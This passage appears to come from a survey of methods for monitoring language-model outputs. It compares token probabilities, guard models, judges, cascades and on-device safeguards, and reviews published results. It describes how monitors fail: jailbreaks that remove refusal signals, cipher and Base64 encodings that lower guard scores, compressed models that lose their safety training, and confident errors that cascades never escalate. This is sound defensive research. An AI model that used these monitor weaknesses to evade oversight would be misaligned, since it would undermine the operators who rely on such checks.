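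This direct comparison covers one kind of failure and one fairly weak model. The task also favored the verifier, which its developers trained for mathematics. The lowest target tested was 5%, which is too high for a service where unsafe outputs are as rare as one in a thousand. A stronger model might have more informative token probabilities, but Schirmer and colleagues did not repeat this part of the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5.

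### No matching test for harmful outputs

No published study appears to make this comparison for harmful outputs, testing token probabilities and a judge on the same answers at the same false alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues monitored harmful conversations, but only with external models.

Those results show that an external model can also be a poor signal. On conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks, even at the most lenient false alarm target. On a different dataset, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters caught nearly all harmful outputs after training on examples from that dataset to recognise harm token by token. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs a signal suited to its task. The data may explain some of the gap, though, because the first dataset contained long conversations and the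 second contained single exchanges.

The closest tests of token probabilities as a signal of harm classify prompts, not outputs. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts on 15 open models. They chose misleading wordings, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with alarming words. Monitors were allowed to flag only as many harmless prompts as the model itself had refused, which was about 4.5% for the typical model.

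| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 23.9% |
| Probability that the reply opens with a refusal | 31.4% |
| The model's actual refusals | 32.1% |
| Small classifier on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Activations just before the reply | 43.9% |

The probability of a refusal added nothing beyond whether the model refused. Llama Guard 3 caught about eight more of every hundred harmful prompts, but still missed most of them.

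Two other studies are more favourable to token probabilities. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on the scores Llama 2 gives to every possible first token of its reply. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the classifier caught 42.5% of toxic prompts, compared with 5.3% for Llama Guard. But it had been trained on about 5,000 prompts from the same dataset used for the test, while Llama Guard had not. Guard models have also improved since then.

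Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, compare how likely the model is to open its reply in two ways:

score = mean log-probability of refusal openings − mean log-probability of agreement openings.

If the refusal openings have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the agreement openings −3.0, the score is 2.5 and the prompt looks harmful. The check doesn't require the model to write either opening, and it took 3 to 15 milliseconds. With Qwen2.5-72B, the check's F1 score averaged 86.1 over five sets of prompts, compared with 85.6 for the best of nine guard models.

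The method lost its advantage on models small enough to run on a laptop. It scored 82.6 on Llama-3.1-8B, 83.4 on Qwen2.5-7B and 79.3 on Qwen3-8B, while a guard model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 84.5. The method also had more trouble with jailbreaks. On the test set with the most jailbreaks, it scored 81.5 with the 72-billion-parameter model, while the best guard scored 89.7.

All these methods measure how inclined the model is to refuse, not how uncertain it is. Measures of general uncertainty did much worse. In Yang and colleagues' tests, prompt perplexity had an F1 score of only 23 to 37, and Nikolenko and colleagues found that a prompt's average entropy carried little information about harm. The entropy gap between refusals and harmful answers concerns outputs rather than prompts, and nobody seems to have tested it against a judge at equal false alarm rates.

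Mishra and colleagues point out that a signal based on refusal can detect when a model nearly refused a request, but not when it had no tendency to refuse. If a jailbreak removes that tendency, it also removes the signal. A separately trained judge can be fooled too, but not necessarily by the same prompt.

A classifier's results on prompts are also a poor guide to which exchanges end in harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on 6,998 pairs of prompts and responses, of which 3.6% were harmful. The best classifier's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.885 when it read the response and 0.052 when it read only the prompt, compared with about 0.036 for guessing. The classifiers were trained with responses, so one trained only on prompts might do better on them.

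The better evidence on harmful outputs comes from activations. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that combines signals from several layers of a language model. It outperformed open guard models on multiple benchmarks, with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. Like the probe that beat GPT-4.1 at predicting unsafe answers, the detector needs labelled examples and access to the model's weights.

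### A judge that follows the reasoning

A judge can also read the reasoning trace as the model writes it. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prompted a general language model to do this, without training it for the task. After each step, the judge receives the problem and all the reasoning so far, and decides whether the latest step contains one of six kinds of error: misreading the task, committing a logical fallacy, miscalculating, looping, drifting off topic or jumping to a conclusion. If it finds one, the system stops the model.

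Of the 600 faulty traces in the test set, 200 contained natural mistakes and 400 came from attacks that corrupt a model's reasoning or trap it in endless repetition. Wang and colleagues counted a success only when a monitor identified the first faulty step. They also measured how often the monitors flagged correct reasoning on maths problems from ProcessBench and on logic and arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Mistake.

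| Monitor | First faulty step found | False alarms, ProcessBench | False alarms, BIG-Bench Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (Gemini 3 Flash) | 92.0% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Maths verifier (Qwen2.5-PRM) | 74.3% | 3.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o checking facts | 53.5% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Redoing each step and comparing | 33.1% | 59.1% | 53.5% |
| Classifier for malicious prompts | 4.7% | 33.7% | 67.5% |

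The maths verifier comes from the same series as the one that beat Mistral's token probabilities. Its false alarm rate rose more than tenfold outside its usual kind of problem. An operator could recalibrate it to remove those false alarms, but it would then miss more errors. The lead over token probabilities could therefore be much smaller on legal or medical reasoning, where neither method has had the same test.

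False alarms also reduced accuracy when the monitors could interrupt a model. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 82.3% to 72.3% with the maths verifier, but was 82.7% with the prompted judge.

Of these methods, redoing each step is the closest to using the model's own signals, and it often failed because the second attempt repeated the mistake. Semantic entropy can also miss mistakes that the model repeats. The comparison did not include token probabilities or stated confidence, so it doesn't show how well they would locate the same errors.

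The 92% figure may be lower in ordinary use, because two thirds of the traces came from attacks, and some of these leave obvious signs such as repeated text. The judge found the first faulty step in only 77% of the logical fallacy cases. Wang and colleagues also exclude harmful content from their definition of unsafe reasoning, so a logically sound plan for making a poison would count as safe.

The judge can run locally instead of in the cloud. Qwen3.5-35B, whose weights anyone can download, found the first faulty step in 90.3% of traces. It could run on a hospital server with enough spare memory, but judging each step requires another call to a model much larger than most local ones.

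### Judges in the making of judge-free monitors

A monitor that runs without a judge model may still depend on one, because the examples used to train, calibrate and test it need labels. In most of the main studies, another model produced those labels.

| Study | Signal tested | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues | Token probabilities, external verifier | o3-mini, with reference solutions |
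| Theron | Stated confidence | Claude Opus 5.5, with reference solutions |
| Chan and colleagues | Activations and text of the trace | Automatic evaluators |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Activations | A guard model |
| Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Content Safety*) | External judge | Three PhD students |

This practice is common in other studies too. *ForeSight* (2026) uses activations at the first token to predict whether the whole response will be harmful, with labels from an external evaluator. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) tests entropy and perplexity against a language model's judgments of whether answers are correct.

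A verifier trained without labels can still depend on a judge model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a step verifier without marked steps or known answers. It uses a language model's token probabilities to judge each step, so the verifier learns that model's judgements, including its mistakes.

The reliability of the labels depends on the task. Checking an answer against a reference is fairly easy. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 outputs in which the judge of correctness disagreed with a person only once. The labels in the Mistral comparison come from this kind of checking, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the verifier's large lead.

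Deciding whether a response is harmful is much harder. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compared automated safety judges with human labels on 194 responses. The best judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, had a kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It also labelled 24% of safe responses as dangerous. Two smaller judges couldn't reliably rank models by how dangerous people found their responses.

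Such errors pass into a monitor in three ways. One is through training, where a classifier learns to reproduce the judge's labels. If the judge labels polite fraud as harmless, the classifier learns to label the activations or words typical of polite fraud as safe. It may average out random mistakes, but it will tend to reproduce consistent ones.

A few wrong labels in the calibration data can shift the threshold, λ. Suppose 5 of the 99 examples labeled "safe" are really harmful, and the signal correctly gives them the five lowest scores. With a 5% target, λ is the fifth-lowest score, so the four examples the monitor may flag are all harmful ones that the judge missed. The monitor would flag none of the 94 truly safe examples, and the mislabeled ones would set λ so low that many other harmful outputs would get through, even though the signal works.

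The opposite mistake, labeling safe answers as harmful, causes false alarms. Suppose a judge labels every safe answer about drugs as harmful, so these answers, which make up 10% of safe traffic, are left out of the safe calibration set. If the monitor flags 5% of the remaining safe answers but 40% of the safe answers about drugs, its real false alarm rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, while the rate measured on the calibration set is 5%.

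Wrong labels from the judge can make a monitor look better or worse in testing than it is. When the judge misses harm, a monitor that also misses it is scored as correct, while one that detects it is scored as raising a false alarm.

Mishra and colleagues got misleading labels from a phrase search rather than a judge model. The search identified refusals by stock phrases, so it missed refusals worded differently. One monitor, which used activations just before the reply, seemed to catch 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals. But when they audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Much of the monitor's apparent gain therefore came from replies in which the model had refused or held back without using a listed phrase.

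People can limit these errors by checking a sample of the labels, but this takes a lot of work. If someone reviews 100 examples that a judge called safe and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which matters when the false alarm target is 1% or 5%.

Labelling also brings back the privacy problem that led some operators to avoid a cloud judge. Calibration examples have to resemble live traffic, and for a hospital the closest match is its model's answers about real patients. Sending even a few hundred of them to a cloud judge would expose patient data. Invented cases would avoid this, but they may differ from real ones in ways that break the guarantee. The hospital could have its own staff label real answers, or label them with a local judge, which could run overnight when the main model isn't using the memory.

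## Small local guard models and selective escalation

A local judge can be much smaller than the model it checks. Some guard models have only about half a billion parameters, few enough for a phone. An operator can save more computation by using an easily computed signal to choose which outputs the guard checks.

### Scoring with two tokens

A guard's verdict alone gives an operator no threshold to adjust, but the probabilities behind the verdict do. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, calculate a score in three steps:

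1. Ask the guard to classify the text, and supply the start of its reply up to the point where the label belongs.
2. Read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token.
3. Compute p(Unsafe) ÷ (p(Safe) + p(Unsafe)).

If "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.27 and "Safe" has 0.70, the score is 0.28. The text passes at the default threshold of 0.5 but triggers an alarm at 0.2. The same calculation works for a guard that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a text is harmful.

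This score is also a token probability, but it reflects the guard's classification of the text rather than how likely the monitored model was to write it.

### Memory and delay on a device

At four bits per parameter, the weights of a 0.6-billion-parameter guard take up about 0.3 GB and those of an 8-billion-parameter guard about 4 GB, and running either model takes additional memory. Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, measured small general-purpose models on an ordinary processor. Qwen2.5-0.5B used 3,637 MiB and took 10.6 seconds to generate up to 50 tokens, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version used 7,960 MiB and took 30.8 seconds. A compressed guard should need far less memory, because both models stored each parameter in 32 bits and the memory figures cover the whole Python process.

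Scoring from a single token helps because each token is slow to generate. At 0.2 seconds or more per token, a guard that wrote 100 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would take over 20 seconds on that machine. A guard that gives only a label still has to read the text, but it doesn't spend time generating reasoning.

A classifier that isn't a generative language model can be faster still. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ELECTRA, a small text classifier, to decide whether a phone's language model should answer a prompt. On three phones, the oldest a Samsung S21, it took between 100 and 160 milliseconds, with an average of about 135. Zhang and colleagues' guard for phone agents took 4.7 seconds, but it had the harder job of reading screens.

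On a balanced test set, the ELECTRA classifier caught 98.4% of the prompts it should have blocked and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the others. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, only about 3% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful. It also checks only the prompt, so it can't detect a harmful reply to a harmless prompt.

Nakka and colleagues give a good reason to keep the guard separate from the monitored model. Compressing a model for a phone can weaken its safety training, and an attacker can publish a model that behaves well until someone compresses it. Three of the seven compressed models they tested answered more than 80% of plainly harmful requests. A signal based on the model's reluctance to answer would be little use for such models, but compressing the monitored model doesn't affect a separate classifier.

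Another option is to train the guard's behaviour into the model and then discard the guard. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* does this with about 100 learned vectors placed before each user's prompt. During training, a guard scores the model's answers, and the vectors are trained to leave safe answers unchanged and replace unsafe ones with a fixed refusal. They add less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation. But they inherit the guard's mistakes, and because they produce no score, the operator has no alarm to record or threshold to change.

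### Eighteen guards on prompts, traces and answers

Those mistakes can be frequent. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 combinations of prompt, reasoning trace and answer. (The test set is unrelated to the agent monitor TRACES.) The 1,993 different prompts were in English and Chinese, and 57% were unsafe. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and versions of both with their refusals removed wrote the traces and answers. Three large language models labelled everything by majority vote, and people relabelled the cases where none of the agreeing models could quote supporting text.

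The table gives F1 scores as percentages for some of the guards, with "unsafe" as the class to detect.

| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8B | 88.27 | 84.26 | 86.11 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88.24 | 76.55 | 81.65 |
| PolyGuard | 8B | 91.17 | 82.57 | 84.15 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 83.53 | 65.91 | 68.68 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85.47 | 71.79 | 81.52 |
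| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 73.14 | 63.08 | 65.95 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 48.37 | 52.85 | 51.01 |
| Average of all 18 | | 75.75 | 66.31 | 70.53 |

For 14 of the 18 guards, prompts were easiest to classify and traces hardest. Developers train most guards on prompts and answers, so traces are unfamiliar to them. Size also matters more for traces. The small YuFeng-XGuard matched the large one on prompts but was almost 8 points behind on traces.

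The choice of guard can matter more than its size, since two of the 0.6-billion-parameter guards beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on all three tasks. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which was used to train the soft prompts, did worst of the guards in the table.

Even the best guard, the large YuFeng-XGuard, would raise too many false alarms at its default setting. It missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. If one answer in a thousand were unsafe, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because many of the safe answers in this test were replies to harmful prompts.

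The guards' F1 scores on answers fell when attackers wrote the request in a cipher or in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. YuFeng-XGuard's score fell to 35.16% and PolyGuard's to 29.89%. An operator could use an ordinary program to detect or decode such text before the guard processes it.

### Why reasoning can make a guard worse

Letting a guard model reason before it gives a verdict usually makes it more accurate, but it can make the guard catch fewer unsafe cases when false alarms must be rare. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Averaged over nine test sets, its accuracy was 80.6% with reasoning and 76.9% without. At a false alarm rate of 1%, however, it caught 13.8% of unsafe cases with reasoning and 40.0% without.

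The table applies these rates to a million outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe.

| Setting | Unsafe outputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, default threshold | 769 | 152,847 |
| With reasoning, 1% false alarms | 138 | 9,990 |
| Without reasoning, 1% false alarms | 400 | 9,990 |

A monitor that runs on every output has to work at values like those in the last two rows, or lower. Accuracy on a balanced test set is weak evidence of how well it will perform there.

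Reasoning hurts detection by pushing the guard's scores towards 0 or 1, even when its verdict is wrong. For example, one user asked for a script for a 60-second video about making money with AI tools. The guard's "Unsafe" score started at 9% but rose to 99% as its reasoning turned to get-rich-quick schemes and people vulnerable to scams. If many safe outputs score this high, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them will also miss many unsafe ones.

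Reasoning had the same effect on guards that check whether an answer agrees with a supplied document. For Lynx, an 8-billion-parameter guard, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0% but lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 46.5% to 35.4%. There were exceptions, such as the reasoning model QwQ-32B on questions about Covid-19, where it made few false alarms and reasoning raised its recall from 26.6% to 70.6%.

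Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence in each safety verdict. The table gives average recall at 1% false alarms.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The guard's stated confidence and its token probabilities ranked cases similarly overall, with a correlation above 0.8. But stated confidence takes only a few values, and too many safe cases share the highest values. On several test sets, no usable threshold on stated confidence caught any unsafe cases. A guard should therefore supply its token probabilities even if it can also state a percentage.

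Averaging the scores with and without reasoning recovered some of the loss. In QwQ-32B's checks against documents, recall was 58.0% with the averaged score, 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with reasoning. Averaging was less reliable for safety. Chegini and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B's mean recall was 33.0% with the averaged score, lower than the 36.1% without reasoning. Averaging also requires running the guard both with and without reasoning, so leaving reasoning off is the better choice on a small device.

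### How a cascade works

A cascade reserves the costlier check for selected cases:

1. A cheap signal, such as a linear probe, scores every output.
2. A rule decides whether to call the costlier checker.
3. If it does, the checker's score replaces the first score, or the system averages the two. Otherwise the first score stands.
4. The system raises an alarm if the final score crosses the threshold.

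The average time or compute per case is c₁ + d · c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts used by the first and second checks and d is the share of cases escalated. If a phone agent escalated 20% of its actions to a guard that takes 4.7 seconds, the guard would add an average of 0.94 seconds per action, though each escalated action would still wait the full 4.7 seconds.

The obvious rule is to escalate when the first score is uncertain. Semantic entropy can serve as this signal, as in Mudgal's pairs of small and large models. The weakness of the rule is that it ignores whether the second checker would do any better. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, replace it with an estimate of what the second check would add:

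value = P₂(correct label) − P₁(correct label),

where P₁ is the probability from the cheap probe and P₂ the one from the costlier checker. If a case is unsafe and they give "unsafe" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.90, escalation is worth 0.60. If the case is safe and they give 0.10 and 0.60, the value is 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50, so escalation would do harm.

The correct label is unknown during use, so a second probe is trained to predict this value from the same activations. The system escalates a case when the prediction exceeds a threshold. The threshold is chosen on a calibration set so that, with 90% confidence, the share of cases escalated stays within a budget.

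The test used activations from Llama-3.2-1B to identify "high-stakes" conversations, in which a mistake or misuse could compromise safety. The larger Gemma-3-27B checked escalated conversations. With an escalation budget of 35%, the learned rule beat the uncertainty rule by 4.0 points in AUROC and 2.8 points in accuracy. These gains are modest, and because half the test cases were high-stakes, the results don't show how well either rule finds rare harmful outputs.

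The learned rule helped more when the second checker was poor. When Llama-3.2-1B itself was the second checker, it was less accurate than the probe. The learned rule escalated no more than about 35% of cases, however large the budget, and at that level its accuracy was 6.6 points above the uncertainty rule's. On a phone, the only available second checker may be weak, and escalating every doubtful case to it could make the monitor worse.

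### Errors that never reach the second checker

A cascade can't catch an unsafe output that the first stage confidently clears. Suppose the first stage receives 1,000 unsafe outputs, flags 500, escalates 200 to a second checker and clears the other 300. Even a perfect second checker can raise recall only from 50% to 70%.

Pona and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to damage someone's car and the assistant explains how to puncture a tyre. The probe classified this conversation as low-stakes with near certainty, so the uncertainty rule ranked it 100th of 128 cases for escalation. A 20% budget covered only about 26 cases, so this one was not sent to Gemma, which would have classified it correctly with near certainty. The rule did escalate a harmless radiology report, which the probe had classified correctly and Gemma got wrong.

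The learned rule made the right choice in both cases. It can still miss confident errors, because its predictions correlated at only 0.33 with the true value of escalating to Gemma. It also uses the same activations as the first probe, so if those activations contain no sign of the problem, neither probe can detect it.

Confident wrong answers go undetected in the same way. This would have happened with most of the high-risk closed-book errors in the radiology study by Wind and colleagues.

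An operator can look for such errors by also escalating a random sample of confident cases. The sample has to be large when unsafe outputs are rare. If the first stage wrongly cleared 300 outputs in a million, a random 1% would contain about three of them.

### Where the difficult cases go

Escalating to the cloud brings back the privacy problem, often for the most sensitive requests. *SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026) describes a system that answers locally when it can and sends uncertain or risky queries to a 70-billion-parameter cloud model. In a pilot with 50 prompts, it sent only 28% to the cloud, but these included eight of the ten safety prompts.

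The system was also slower than sending every query to the cloud, averaging 5.1 seconds per query instead of 4.5, because it tried the local models first. On the 40 questions with known answers, it scored 25.0%, compared with 22.5% for a local model alone and 47.5% for the cloud model. Most of the difficult questions evidently never reached the cloud model, though the pilot is too small to rule out a better design.

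### SAFESHIELD, a system that stays local

Zhou and colleagues built SAFESHIELD from existing safeguards around Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run locally. It makes four decisions about each request:

1. **Admission.** A list of harmless patterns lets some requests straight through. For the rest, pattern rules and a small classifier for jailbreaks decide whether to reject the request.
2. **Routing.** The system compares the request with stored examples and has a language model choose its type. A sign of self-harm, for instance, adds special instructions for the reply.
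3. **Evidence.** The system searches a document collection and gives the model any passages that match well enough.
4. **Release.** Filters check the answer for harmful content. The model also answers several more times to test whether its answers agree, and checks its answer against any retrieved passages.

The release stage combines separate filters with the model's own signals. If a check fails, the system replaces the answer with a safe alternative. It also logs each decision with the rule and evidence behind it, so an operator can see which stage let a bad answer through.

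On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SAFESHIELD blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones and 10.5% of the harmless ones. Qwen3-4B on its own refused 69.0% and 1.5%, respectively. SAFESHIELD's false-positive rate is high for a general assistant, though perhaps acceptable for one with a narrow purpose.

On another 400 harmful prompts, the share that produced unsafe answers fell from 15.75% to 0.25%. Removing the output checks did not change this result, while removing the input check raised the share to 6.75%. The input check also cut the average time per request from 4.0 seconds to 0.3 seconds, because requests rejected there never reached the model.

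The connections between stages also mattered. When the system recorded rejections at admission but didn't act on them, the share of harmful requests that got through rose from 18.5% to 46.0%. When the release stage no longer received the retrieved passages, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mostly because it blocked good answers.

In a broader test of 600 cases, SAFESHIELD handled 498 correctly. It did best on questions likely to produce invented facts (97% correct) and worst on harmful outputs (70%). Many of the harmful-output cases required a value judgement, such as how to treat a comparison between protected groups. Checks on the request can't settle such cases, and a small local model may not judge them well either.

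### When nothing can be escalated

If an offline device has no better checker to call, the system must handle doubtful cases itself. The best way to handle them depends on the type of failure.

When the cloud is unavailable, Dahshan and colleagues' system refuses risky queries or gives a safe local reply. If a query is merely difficult, the system returns its best local answer, even though that answer is likely to be wrong. Refusal suits requests that look harmful, but if the system also refused difficult queries to avoid errors, a local model that is often uncertain would refuse many queries.

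Delay works when the answer isn't urgent. A hospital could hold a doubtful discharge letter until a doctor has read it or a larger local model is free. It can't do the same with a question from an emergency room, where a visible warning may be more useful than a late answer.

Asking the user helps when information is missing or an agent is about to do something irreversible. Before transferring money, a phone agent could show the recipient and amount and wait for confirmation. Confirmation doesn't protect against a user who wants the harmful result, and people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading.

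Restricting an agent's tools limits the damage it can do. In Shahriar and Mastoi's tests, the best of five small models produced a correct tool call 79% of the time, and only after a program had cleaned up its output. They recommend checking the format of every call, giving the agent only the permissions its task needs, and escalating consequential actions. If there is nobody to escalate to, the operator can disable those actions, so that an assistant can draft an email but not send it. These limits don't depend on a score, so they hold even when the model is confidently wrong, but they don't prevent errors in written answers, such as a wrong dose.
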